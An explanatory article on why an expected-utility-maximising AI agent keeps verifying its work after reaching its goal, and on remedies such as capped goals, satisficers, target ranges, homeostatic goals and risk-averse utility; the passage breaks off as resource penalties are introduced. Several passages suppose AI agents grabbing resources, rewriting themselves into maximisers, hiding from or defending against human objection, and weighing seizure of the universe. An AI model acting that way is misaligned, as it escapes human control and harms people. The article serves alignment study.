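# Penalising an AI agent for wasted resources after it has achieved its goal

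## Why an agent that has reached its goal keeps working

A resource penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's score for the time, energy, computation or matter it uses. The idea comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make artificial agents pursue what people intend, and it addresses the concern that even an agent with a small goal may keep using resources after reaching it. An agent whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more steel. On the standard theory of how such agents choose, an agent whose goal is to make one batch of paperclips also has a use for more steel after it finishes the batch. More steel, sensors and computing power can all raise the estimated probability that the batch is complete and correct, and the goal doesn't specify what probability is high enough.

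### Agents, utility and instrumental goals

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) describes an artificial agent, very roughly, as an AI system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. A large language model that only answers questions hardly fits this description. The same model fits it better inside a program that takes an objective from a user, has the model make a plan, carries out the plan and revises it as results come in.

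A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. Actions rarely have certain outcomes, so the agent also needs a way to score gambles. The usual score is expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. An action with a 90% chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 10% chance of an outcome worth 0 has an expected utility of 0.9. An expected utility maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility. Tarsney adopts the field's standard assumption that agents are expected utility maximisers, but he calls it a substantive assumption and doubts the argument that any sufficiently optimised system must become one. The argument that an agent will keep checking its work endlessly is about agents that do maximise expected utility.

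An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks only because it helps with another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argued that a few instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that they raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, unchanged final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He includes resources because matter, energy and computing time can serve almost any project, including, on his account, making sure that an earlier project worked.

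### A million paperclips, a cauldron and a pink car

Bostrom's best-known case is in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "infrastructure profusion", his name for an AI that builds a vast apparatus for a modest goal. The AI's task is to make exactly one million paperclips. It keeps working after it has made them because its sensors could be faulty, its memory of the production run false, or its count off by one. John Danaher, in a 2014 commentary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, quotes the key step in the argument, that a sensible Bayesian agent (one that revises its probabilities as evidence comes in) "would never assign exactly zero probability" to the hypothesis that it has failed. The AI might therefore build an enormous computer to think harder about obscure ways in which it could have fallen short.

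A footnote to the 2012 paper already contained the idea, with 32 paperclips instead of a million. In Bostrom's example, the agent runs a batch of tests on the finished paperclips, then another in case the first missed something, and so on, gathering resources to run the tests.

Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took his version from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. In the transcript of his 2017 talk at Google, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Mickey writes the broom a utility function:

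$$U_{broom} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty} \end{cases}$$

The broom then searches its available actions for one with a high expected score. The function doesn't reward it for each bucket or for flooding the workshop. Yet a broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, and that has spare resources, will look for ways to use them to raise that probability. It fetches more pails in case the cauldron leaks, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim. The slides for Soares's talk *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* express this as an inequality, in which a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron has higher expected utility than a 99.9% chance.

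The pink car example comes from *Mild optimization*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of alignment ideas. Mild optimization means doing a task adequately without pushing the score as high as it will go. People who ask a powerful AI to paint one car pink want it to paint the car and stop. Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if it has painted at least one car pink and 0 otherwise. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success ranks above a plan with a 0.999 chance, and if turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it very slightly more likely that at least one car is pink, that plan ranks highest of all. The article describes the utility to be gained as having "no upper bound", which is imprecise because expected utility here cannot exceed 1. The agent keeps working because its expected utility never quite reaches 1.

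### How doubt keeps the work going

When utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, expected utility is simply the probability of success. Write $p$ for that probability:

$$E[U] = p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times 0 = p$$

The agent therefore ranks its options only by $p$. Suppose it has finished the task and is 99% sure of this. It can stop now, with an expected utility of 0.99, or do a round of checking and repair that halves the remaining doubt.

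To see what such a round does, imagine 10,000 agents in the same position. For 9,900 of them the task really is done; for 100 something has gone wrong without their knowing it. A round of checks exposes half of the hidden failures, and the agents put those right. Now 9,950 have succeeded, which is 99.5%. Another round rescues 25 more and brings the figure to 99.75%, and the round after that brings it to 99.875%. In general, the doubt left after $n$ rounds is

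$$1 - p_n = \frac{0.01}{2^n}$$

and the $n$th round adds that same amount, $0.01/2^n$, to expected utility. After ten rounds the chance of an undetected failure is about one in 100,000. After thirty it is about one in 100 billion.

All the rounds together can never add more than 0.01, the doubt that the agent started with, and a person would stop around the third. But each round adds something, so if the agent incurs no penalty for a round, a plan with one more round always scores higher. The agent will keep working even if it has no desire for power or steel, as long as its score rises with probability and it has opportunities to raise that probability without penalty.

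The agent keeps testing because a test might reveal a fault that it could then fix. If it could only inspect the paperclips, and never change them or the machine, inspection would not raise its expected utility, since an honest inspection leaves confidence unchanged on average. Bostrom defines the value of a piece of information as the difference between the utility the agent can expect if it decides with the information and the utility it can expect if it decides without it. In the standard models, that value is never negative, and it is zero when the information will never affect any decision.

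### Checking, overproduction and insurance

In the strict sense, over-verification means that an agent that has reached its goal spends more and more resources to become surer that it has. The same calculation also leads to two other behaviours, which people discussing the paperclip case often confuse with over-verification.

An agent that is unsure whether it has reached its goal may overproduce, making more than the task required. Suppose it must make at least a million sound paperclips, one clip in a thousand is defective at random, and it cannot tell which. If it makes exactly a million, about a thousand will be defective, so it needs to make a little over 1,001,000 for an even chance of success. Another hundred clips raise the probability to about 99.9%, and a hundred more bring the chance of failure below one in a billion. The agent can reduce its doubt this way without inspecting any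 clips. In the Bostrom passage that Danaher quotes for IEET, the AI makes more paperclips to reduce the tiny probability that it has not yet made a million. If the task is to make *exactly* a million, spares would spoil the result, so the agent would put its effort into counting and measuring.

The other reason is insurance, which means protecting something the agent could still lose. Bostrom mentions backup systems and perimeter defences. He argues that even an agent that cares only about one small region of space would have reason to harvest resources from outside it, partly to compute better uses for the resources inside and partly to build stronger defences. Insurance has value only if the goal refers to a lasting state of affairs, such as a broom's goal of keeping a cauldron full. An agent that scores 1 for having painted a car pink at some time has no such state to guard, because no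 later accident can change the fact that it painted the car, though it may still have a reason to protect its ability to check and repair its work.

Soares's broom is insuring against a possible leak when it carries more water, and overproducing when it pours past the rim in case "full" means more than it seems to. If it measured the water level repeatedly, it would be over-verifying. A designer who rewrites a goal to rule out one of these behaviours can easily leave the others in place, as happens in the paperclip case when "at least" is changed to "exactly".

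### What the argument assumes

It is easy to slide from "more resources never hurt" to "more resources always help". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out what is strictly provable. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of policies (complete plans of action) open to an agent now, and let $\Pi_2$ be a larger set that contains all of them, open to it once it has more resources. If the old policies keep their values and stay available at no extra cost, then

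$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \geq \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi)$$

which is to say that the best the agent can do with the larger set is at least as good as the best it can do with the smaller one. "At least as good" leaves room for "exactly as good". Steel that the agent cannot turn into a useful test, spare or repair leaves its score where it was and gives it no reason to fetch the steel. *Mild optimization* states the stronger condition that would make an agent use up all the energy in the universe: for every prospect there has to be a better one that takes one more erg (a very small unit of energy). The agent with the halving doubt meets that condition by construction, because the example hands it a fresh round every time.

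Outside the example, an agent that has reached its goal keeps working only if it never becomes certain that it has succeeded, some available action would reduce its doubt, the resources have no better use, and acting does not itself endanger the goal.

Bostrom argues that the agent's doubt never reaches zero because whether a million paperclips exist is an empirical question, on which the agent has only fallible evidence. Designers also have good reason not to let an agent round its doubts down to zero, since a Bayesian agent that assigns a hypothesis zero probability can never correct the mistake, whatever it later observes. In practice, though, a program that stores the probability of success as an ordinary 64-bit floating-point number would, in the halving example, register exactly 1 after 48 rounds and then assign no value to another round. This accident of arithmetic is a poor safeguard,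 because a program that stored the probability of failure instead would go on for about a thousand rounds.

Danaher, writing for IEET, admits that he does not know what to make of an argument that lets such remote possibilities count. His unease is reasonable when it concerns how much weight people should give outlandish predictions about AI, but it is a weaker objection to the explanation of why the agent keeps working. For an agent with free resources and no other concerns, even a probability of one in a trillion is a reason to act, because the agent has no competing reason to stop.

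**Some action reduces the doubt.** The halving example overstates how much repeated checks help. If a camera systematically misreads the paperclips, a thousand more looks through it will not expose the error. After the first few rounds, reducing the doubt further takes a different kind of evidence, such as a second camera of another make, a set of scales, or a laboratory. This is part of why checking can lead an agent to acquire more resources. But some doubts cannot be reduced by any available test. Bostrom suggests that the AI might worry that it has merely hallucinated making the clips. Later checks would reveal a passing hallucination, but if the hallucination lasted, the agent would hallucinate the test results too. Checks that come out the same way whether or not the goal was met have no value to the agent. A deadline can also make checking worthless, because the agent cannot repair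 a failure once nothing it does can change the result.

**The resources have no better use.** Bostrom states this condition in his footnote: the agent with 32 paperclips keeps testing only if doing so has no relevant downside for it and no alternative action has a higher expected utility. Most replies to the argument start from this condition, and the most common is that real agents want several things. People stop checking that the front door is locked, for example, mainly because they have other things to do.

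Suppose each round of checks takes an hour of computing, and the agent has another task on which an hour would add 0.001 to its total utility. The first four rounds of checking would add 0.005, 0.0025, 0.00125 and 0.000625. The agent runs three rounds and then switches to the other task, because the fourth round would add less than 0.001. Economists call the 0.001 it would give up by running the fourth round the opportunity cost of that round.

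Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that some things would help with almost any goal from the claim that agents will actually pursue those things. He argues that the usual statements of instrumental convergence jump from the first to the second. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Anyone who argues that an agent will pursue something because it is useful must therefore also show that the agent does not care enough about other things to hold back.

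How much other goals reduce over-verification depends on what those goals are. While a broom with three cauldrons to fill still has an empty one, checking the full ones takes time away from filling it. Once all three are full, the broom has a small doubt about each and nothing to do but check them. Adding finite tasks therefore only postpones the checking. An open-ended goal, such as earning as much money as possible, does soon give the agent something more rewarding to do than check, but it also gives the agent a new use for unlimited resources. A goal restrains the agent from acquiring resources if acquiring them would damage that goal. Thorstad's scruples about the bank are one example, and concern for the forest that stands where the new laboratory would go would be another.

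Soares deliberately gives his broom no such concern. In the MIRI transcript he sets its utility function beside a fragment of Mickey's own, which gives minus 10 for a flooded workshop and minus 1,000,000 for a death, "and a whole lot more". His point is compatible with Thorstad's, since a maximiser with the short function behaves like the broom, while one with the long function, correctly weighted, mostly does not. They disagree about which kind of agent people will build. Thorstad thinks that systems trained on a vast range of human writing are unlikely to overlook the considerations missing from the broom's function. He reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, whether it would give every living person tumours if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model can state the competing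 considerations when asked, but weak evidence about how an agent built on such a model would rank its options halfway through a long task, when it has spare computing time and nobody has asked about those considerations.

A reader makes a blunter version of the cost objection in a comment on *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. The reader argues that energy and budgets are always limited, and that nobody would pay the electricity bill of a machine that never stopped optimising. That is probably true, but the bill falls on the owner. It changes the agent's choice only if the owner can cut off the supply, or if the designer has written a penalty for each check into the utility function.

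Acquiring resources also uses resources, but Bostrom argues that an agent with mature technology could collect much of the reachable universe using only the resources needed to launch a single self-copying space probe, so even very small benefits would justify the launch. On his analysis, discounting the future would not change this, because the discount would shrink the present value of the resources needed for a later probe just as fast as the present value of what the probe would bring back. He grants that an agent without such technology may often find that expansion is not worth the resources it takes.

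**Acting does not endanger the goal.** Acquisition can take time, alter the environment or provoke responses that make it less valuable, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, and the calculation has to include those effects. Human resistance is the obvious one. Suppose each round of checking carries a probability $r$ of wrecking the finished work, perhaps because people object to the means. If the doubt before the round is $d$, the round now changes expected utility by roughly

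$$\frac{d}{2} - r$$

With $r$ at one in a million, the agent of the halving example runs thirteen rounds and stops, since the fourteenth would add only about six ten-millionths. Because $d$ keeps shrinking and $r$ does not, any fixed risk above zero of a backlash, an accident or a surprise from nature eventually exceeds the chance that the agent has miscounted its paperclips. An agent that thought this through would leave the planet alone to protect its own paperclips.

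This is the best reply to the argument, but it applies to fewer cases than it first appears to. It works well for an ongoing goal, such as a yearly quota of paperclips, because people who switched the factory off would prevent every future batch. If the goal is a single batch that is already in the warehouse, people can shut the agent down without touching the clips. The agent then loses only the chance to make further checks, which by that stage is worth almost nothing. So $r$ may be zero, or close to it, for the finished one-off tasks that cause the problem. The risk also comes more from seizing resources than from checking, so an agent deterred from taking over a power station could still run tests all night on the machines it already has.

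$r$ is not fixed either. It depends on how strong the agent is compared with whoever might object, and the agent may be able to lower it by spending resources on secrecy or defence, which is another form of insurance. Bostrom's most sweeping conclusions concern what he calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals or opposition, and he accepts that competition among agents of similar power complicates these conclusions in ways nobody fully understands. Tarsney reaches a related view through formal analysis. In many situations, we cannot rank the agent's options by how much power they give unless we know its final goals, so instrumental convergence predicts little about what it will do. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

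Apart from these exceptions, the argument still covers an expected utility maximiser that has a finite goal, can check and repair its work, has no other goal that its spending would harm, and has resources it can use without putting the result at risk. The extreme case is Bostrom's singleton, which nobody has built. A more ordinary case is an agent that finishes a programming job at midnight, has paid-up computing time until morning, faces no opposition and has nothing else to do. If it maximises the probability that the job is done, it will keep testing until the time runs out. Its reasoning is the same as the singleton's, but the damage is limited to a night's electricity because that is all the agent could get for free.

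## Capping the goal: maximum scores, target ranges and "good enough" thresholds

An obvious remedy for an agent that never finishes is to build some notion of "enough" into its goal. The designer adds no penalty for using resources and changes only the goal term, the part of the utility function that scores the result. The goal term can cap the score, let the agent stop once its expected score is high enough, penalise excess as well as shortage, or make each further unit of success add less to the score than the last. These formulas look similar but produce agents that behave very differently.

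### A ceiling on the score

Suppose an agent makes paperclips, and $n$ is the number of sound clips that exist at the end. If its utility is simply $n$, every clip adds 1 and the agent never runs out of reasons to make another. A bounded utility function, which has a highest value that no outcome can exceed, does not necessarily change this. The function $n/(n+1)$ never exceeds 1, yet it gives 0.9 for nine clips, 0.99 for 99 and 0.999 for 999, so more clips are always better. To make extra clips worthless the function has to go flat, as it does if the designer caps the count at nine:

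$$E[\min(n, 9)]$$

The agent scores any number of clips above nine as nine, then averages the scores over the outcomes it thinks possible.

When the score is capped at nine clips, extra clips keep some value as spares, but only the first few add much. Suppose each clip has an independent 1% chance of a hidden defect. Nine clips then give an expected score of 8.91. The tenth clip adds 0.086, the eleventh 0.004 and the twelfth 0.00015. Without the cap, each of these would add 0.99.

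The cap does much less to discourage checking, because an unpenalised round of checks and repairs still brings the expected score a little closer to the maximum of nine. In the discussion of *Creating a satisficer*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2015) accepts that his own starting point, a bounded utility function whose maximum is easy to reach, has this problem. He says the function is still not safe to give to a maximiser, which can keep using the universe to gain tiny amounts of expected utility, to be surer of reaching the maximum.

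### A threshold on the expectation

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option that reaches a set threshold instead of looking for the best one. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, applies the threshold to expected utility. His example is an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose threshold is nine. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten clips, its expected utility reaches the threshold (0.9 × 10 = 9), so it does not need to make more or count the ones it has.

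A commenter on the post wrote this design as

$$\min(E[n], 9)$$

and compared it with the capped version. The agent now averages first and applies the limit afterwards. To show why the order matters, the commenter imagined a gamble with a $10^{-100}$ chance of producing $10^{101}$ paperclips. If it produces nothing the rest of the time, the average is $10^{-100} \times 10^{101} = 10$ clips.

| Option | $E[\min(n,9)]$ | $\min(E[n],9)$ |
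|---|---|---|
| Nine clips for certain | 9 | 9 |
| A 90% chance of ten clips, otherwise none | 8.1 | 9 |
| A $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ clips, otherwise none | $9 \times 10^{-100}$ | 9 |

The capped agent turns the gamble down and makes nine clips. The agent with the threshold finds the gamble acceptable, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. It would accept the gamble for the same reason that it leaves its ten probable clips uncounted, which is that a large enough possible total makes up for any amount of doubt.

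A designer can avoid the gamble by combining the cap with a threshold, so that the agent accepts any plan for which $E[\min(n,9)]$ is at least, for example, 8.9. A very high score then can't compensate for a high chance of failure, and the agent may still stop with some doubt left. But the threshold has to apply at a particular moment. One participant in the discussion of the post observed that if the designer also requires expected utility never to fall below the threshold again, the agent can easily comply by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as it reaches the threshold, because it then can't receive any evidence that would lower its estimate.

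### Sally and the game show

Armstrong's main claim in 2011 was that a satisficer able to modify itself would probably not stay a satisficer. Write $U$ for the utility function. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected $U$, and a satisficer sometimes takes another, so in general

$$E(U \mid \text{an agent maximises } U) \geq E(U \mid \text{an agent satisfices } U)$$

A satisficer may need a complicated plan to reach its threshold but find it simple to rewrite its own code. It can turn itself into a maximiser, which then does the planning. Since the rewrite is enough to reach the threshold, the satisficer doesn't need to look for another option. Armstrong concluded that, unless designers find a very good way to ban this kind of rewrite, people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

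Several readers asked why an agent that could reach its threshold anyway would bother. A commenter called BruceyB answered with a case in which the agent cannot reach it any other way. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight clips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because nine meets her threshold. Before the toss, her prospects are

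$$\tfrac{1}{2}(8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(9) = 8.5 \quad \text{as a satisficer}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10) = 9 \quad \text{as a maximiser}$$

Only the second figure reaches nine, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser before the coin lands.

Armstrong added the example to his post. It shows that a satisficer can have a reason to change, though a smaller change than becoming a maximiser would do. Sally only needs to bind herself to refuse the first prize. With a threshold of 8.75, she could instead promise to let a second coin toss decide whether she refuses, which would give her exactly 8.75. She lacks a way to commit herself in advance, and becoming a maximiser is one crude way to get it. Armstrong drew a different lesson, that an agent which chose whole policies in advance would refuse the nine from the start and so would often behave like a maximiser without rewriting itself.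 A commenter replied that such an agent would still be closer to the original satisficer. Whenever several policies pass the threshold, it can choose among them by whatever rule it had before.

Another reader thought the argument rested on a badly specified utility function. Armstrong had given the agent a utility that rises with every clip, then added the threshold as a separate restriction. Any agent that can drop such a restriction will do so. The reader compared this to describing an honest man as someone who wants to maximise money but lives under laws he can suspend at will. If the designer builds the threshold into the function, so that utility rises to nine and stays there, the agent is indifferent between becoming a maximiser and staying as it is.

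Armstrong answered that the reader's satisficer, which has the threshold inside its utility function, is already a utility maximiser with a bounded function, while satisficers on his own definition tend to become maximisers. He concluded that they disagreed only about what to call a satisficer, and the reader largely agreed.

They settled too quickly, because the reader's formula limits the *expected* number of clips. In the standard theory, a utility function scores outcomes, but this formula scores whole gambles. If the limit applies to outcomes, Armstrong is right, and the agent is a capped maximiser that keeps checking. If it applies to the expectation, the agent is not an expected utility maximiser and may stop checking. But moving the threshold inside does not help Sally, for whom 8.5 is still less than 9. Where a satisficer and a maximiser would both reach the threshold, the satisficer's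 indifference between them is a weak safeguard, because it has no reason to avoid becoming a maximiser.

### What happens among the acceptable options

Armstrong (2015), in *Defining a limited satisficer*, says that the usual definition of a satisficer leaves the agent's behaviour undefined, because it allows many pathological plans. The definition requires only that the chosen option reach the threshold, although people picture a satisficer as an agent that makes the least effort needed and leaves the rest of the world alone. A commenter gave the example of an agent that finds "make ten paperclips" acceptable. If "make ten paperclips and kill all humans" scores about the same, the agent may choose whichever its search finds first.

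A "good enough" threshold also allows over-verification. A plan to make the paperclips and stop may pass with a 99% chance of success, but so would a plan to make them and then test them until the power runs out, because the testing raises that chance.

Armstrong's response was to list the properties he wanted, on the principle that a designer who wants a feature has to define it. His list relies on imagining other agents that pursue quite different goals. For many such agents:

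- it should be of little value to change the satisficer's goal to their own, or to trade with it;
- its existence should tell them little about the future;
- its existence should barely affect how well their own goals turn out.

He also wanted it to give no effective help to a maximiser of its own goal, to put up no effective resistance to an agent trying to minimise that goal, and to avoid causing large impacts for small gains. An ordinary satisficer does not meet the condition about resistance. As a commenter noted, if an opponent keeps pushing the score below the threshold, the satisficer will use everything it has to push it back up.

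Another commenter offered a more traditional definition, with three parts: a function $u$ that scores possible solutions, a threshold $u_0$, and an order in which the agent considers the solutions. The agent takes the first one that reaches the threshold. Its good behaviour then depends on the order, which should run from the least effort and harm to the most. An agent asked to keep a room at the right brightness would consider adjusting the curtains very early, launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and a mission to destroy the sun so late that it would almost certainly never get there. With $c(x)$ as the measure of effort and harm, the ideal is

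$$\min_x \; c(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u(x) > u_0$$

An agent like this would not over-verify. If a plan without extra checks has a 99% chance of success and the threshold is 98%, that plan comes earlier in the order than the same plan with extra checks. The difficulty is now in defining $c$, because if it leaves out computing time or some kind of harm, the order will not favour plans that use less of that time or cause less of that harm.

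Armstrong's *Creating a satisficer*, from the same month, tries to do without an explicit measure by having two maximisers with conflicting aims agree on the satisficer. Let $u$ be the task and $v$ some other utility function. The designer maximises $u - v$, without yet knowing what $u$ and $v$ are. It can affect the world only by designing a satisficer, which receives $u$ later. A second agent, the verifier, maximises $\varepsilon u + v$, where $\varepsilon$ is very small. The verifier decides only whether to allow the satisficer, and it assumes that it will later be free to pursue $v$ itself. The designer won't propose a satisficer that raises $v$ much, and the verifier will veto one that lowers it much. Because the designer doesn't know $v$, its best option is a satisficer that changes little except $u$.

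A commenter worked out the verifier's condition. It allows the satisficer only if

$$\varepsilon \, \Delta u > -\Delta v$$

where $\Delta$ means the change that the satisficer makes. Take a task worth 1 if at least one paperclip exists, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.001. A round of checks that raises the chance of success from 99% to 99.5% adds 0.005 to expected $u$, which the verifier values at 0.000005. If the verifier could use the same electricity to add more than that to $v$, it has reason to veto a design that includes the round. So the satisficer would stop early because another agent wants the resources, although its own goal still favours another check.

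Whether the scheme would be safe is doubtful. The commenter jessicata pointed out that it controls only the *expected* value of $v$. A satisficer could pick one of many utility functions at random, or its exact opposite, and let an agent with that goal take over the world. For each candidate $v$ the possible gains and losses would roughly cancel, so the expected value would hardly move, while the actual result would probably be terrible for people. Another commenter suggested replacing the two maximisers with the formula

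$$E[u] - (E[v] - v_0)^2$$

where $v_0$ is the value of $v$ expected if the agent does nothing. This is much simpler, and it is an early form of impact penalty, but cancelling gains against losses defeats it in the same way. Armstrong described his own design as an initial idea.

### Punishing too much as well as too little

The reader who wanted the threshold inside the utility function also suggested giving the agent a target range. The agent scores 1 if the expected number of clips lies between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. An agent with this goal has a reason not to become an ordinary paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser would overshoot the range.

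If a target range applies to the actual count, spares can spoil the result, as they can with an order for exactly a million clips, so the agent has to rely on counting. Suppose it aims for 100 clips and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two clips. It has about a 32% chance of falling outside a range of 98 to 102, but only about a one in 1.7 million chance of falling outside a range of 90 to 110. The wider range removes nearly all the value of checking, but an agent that faces no penalty for checking still has a reason to reduce the remaining risk.

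A range on the expectation works differently, and Armstrong (2017), in *Agents that don't become maximisers*, analyses it as part of a wider class. These agents maximise $f(E(U))$, where $f$ neither always rises nor always falls. He describes an agent that can take actions worth 0, 5 or 10 and wants its expected utility to lie between 4 and 6. Chance will remove one of the three actions, and the agent must then choose between the other two. One policy is to choose 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. Its average is

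$$\frac{0 + 5 + 10}{3} = 5$$

which is what the agent wants. Yet these choices go round in a circle, so no ranking of the three actions could produce them, and an expected utility maximiser always has a ranking. The six fixed policies that do follow a ranking miss the target, because changing any one choice in the circle moves the average by at least 5/3.

An ordinary satisficer's $f$ is a step function that only goes up, so if it accepts one policy, it also accepts any policy with higher expected utility. A satisficer can therefore always choose to maximise, but a maximiser won't always accept satisficing, which explains why satisficers tend to become maximisers rather than the reverse. A target range breaks this pattern because it also rules out policies whose expected utility is too high.

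That is not enough for reflective stability, which means that an agent would not choose to change how it makes decisions. Armstrong notes that if the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11, the agent would choose to modify itself before it learns which action is no longer available. In the comments, he calls the design highly unstable and expects it to turn quickly into something else, though not generally into a maximiser.

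A commenter asked what would stop such an agent from gathering unlimited resources to raise its chance of staying in range from 99.9% to 99.999%. Armstrong replied that the agent could do this but would not have to. If the acceptable range of expected utility is 0.8 to 1, a plan with a 90% chance of success is already within it, and would still be if a suspicion about faulty sensors lowered that chance to 89%.

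The same freedom gives an agent whose estimate already lies in the target range a reason to avoid learning anything that might move it. Armstrong gives the example of someone who wants to hold a belief with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and who should therefore avoid watching a videotape that would settle the matter. The range also fails to rule out the extreme plans it was meant to prevent. In his first example, tossing a coin between the action worth 10 and the action worth 0 has an expected value of exactly 5, so the agent may adopt a plan with a 50% chance of pursuing the maximum. Later work on aspirations, such as *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, also starts from agents that aim for a target expected value.

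### Homeostatic goals

A homeostatic goal is a goal of keeping a quantity near a set point, so that too much is as bad as too little. Body temperature is the standard example. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that most biological needs have this form and that AI agents should have several such goals at once. He proposes penalising the squared distance from each set point. For one quantity $x$ with set point $x^*$, the utility is

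$$U(x) = -(x - x^*)^2$$

and with several quantities the agent adds up the penalties, each with its own weight. Because the errors are squared, one large error is worse than many small ones, and the agent turns to whichever need is furthest off. Pihlakas gives the example of an AI with a target of 100 paperclips. Once it has roughly that many, and its other needs are in order, he expects it to rest and not to scan the universe for further improvements.

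The formula does not deliver this for an expected utility maximiser. If the agent's estimate of $x$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ (the average squared error of the estimate), then

$$E[U] = -(\mu - x^*)^2 - \sigma^2$$

The second term penalises uncertainty. If the agent's best estimate is exactly 100 clips, with a standard deviation of two, its expected score is −4. If it then takes a measurement that halves the variance, and adds or removes clips to bring its new estimate back to 100, the expected score rises to −2. Two more such rounds raise it to −1 and then to −0.5. A thermostat, by contrast, comes to rest because it responds to the temperature reading without accounting for the chance that the reading is wrong. Pihlakas draws on control theory, where many controllers work like the thermostat, and his expectation of rest is reasonable for agents of that kind.

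Squaring also makes unlikely disasters matter more. Pihlakas (2025), in *Research agenda for training aligned AIs*, points out that squared-error goals are bounded only from above, so a deviation can lower the score without limit. A one-in-a-million chance that a faulty machine has made 10,000 clips too many lowers the expected score by $10^{-6} \times 10{,}000^2 = 100$, twenty-five times as much as the ordinary miscount. For an agent that scores 1 or 0, the same risk would lower the expected score by only a millionth of a point. The squared goal therefore gives the agent a much stronger reason to investigate the machine and to guard it.

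In the earlier post, Pihlakas describes a version of the checking problem in which an AI with a very strong safety constraint might use the whole universe's resources to verify that it is safe. He proposes giving safety checks diminishing returns as well. But diminishing returns are not enough. In the example above, the gains already halve with every round, and the agent still continues because nothing else has become more valuable than the next round.

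Pihlakas relies on the agent's other goals, which excessive effort on one goal would upset. These can include leaving the environment undisturbed, an aim shared by *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), which tries to define low impact in general. This approach works to the extent that the agent's checks upset one of its other goals. Pihlakas also notes that a request for 100 paperclips rarely means keeping them in a box for ever, because someone will come and take them away, and a goal that reflects this gives the agent less to guard.

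Pihlakas's research agenda lists other weaknesses. A badly chosen set point can make an agent do damage while it pursues a target it cannot reach, and an adversary can manipulate the agent by pushing one of the quantities it regulates far out of range. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) had already presented simple simulated environments for testing such goals.

### Diminishing returns and the price of certainty

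The squared penalty is one example of a concave function, whose graph bends so that each further unit adds less than the one before. Pihlakas recommends another kind for things an agent can usefully stockpile, such as money. There the utility keeps rising, but ever more slowly, usually like a logarithm. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value all resources in a concave way, with the utility function

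$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where $w$ is the agent's wealth and $\alpha$ sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. The function rises towards 1 and never exceeds it.

The proposal is mainly about rebellion. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 per dollar, and a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of seizing the universe and a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. Seizing the universe is worth almost exactly 1, so the attempt is worth 0.5. If the AI believes there is a 51% chance that people will pay it what they promise, it prefers to cooperate as soon as

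$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5$$

which happens at a promised payment of about $394. An agent like this has no use for a galaxy of spare steel if getting it involves much risk. It is an ordinary expected utility maximiser, and Forethought argues that this makes its preferences reflectively stable, since the usual arguments that catch agents in contradictions do not apply to it. Whether training can produce such preferences is a separate matter, but Forethought reports that in the experiments of Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones.

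With this utility function, the risk aversion that makes the agent reluctant to rebel also makes it willing to spend heavily on checking its work. Suppose the agent expects $2,000 and has a 1% doubt that the money will arrive. An agent indifferent to risk would give up at most $20 to remove the doubt. For the risk-averse agent, a 99% chance of $2,000 has a utility of 0.99, the same as a certain $461, so it would give up about $1,539 to be sure. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter wrote that diminishing marginal utility is also necessary to prevent AIs from finishing a task and then burning the world's resources to be really sure they had measured correctly, but for this utility function the effect is closer to the opposite.

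A cap is the easiest of these goal terms to specify, and it removes the incentive for unlimited production. Once the agent has made nine usable paperclips and a few spares, it gains nothing by turning more steel into paperclips. It can still use steel to build scales, cameras and laboratories for checking the clips, because becoming more certain that it has nine raises its expected score. A "good enough" threshold lets the agent stop despite some remaining doubt, but gives it no reason to prefer stopping to making another check that carries no penalty.

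## Charging the agent for time, energy and computation

A resource penalty gives the agent a reason to stop by charging it for carrying on. In the simplest form, the agent maximises

$$U - \lambda R$$

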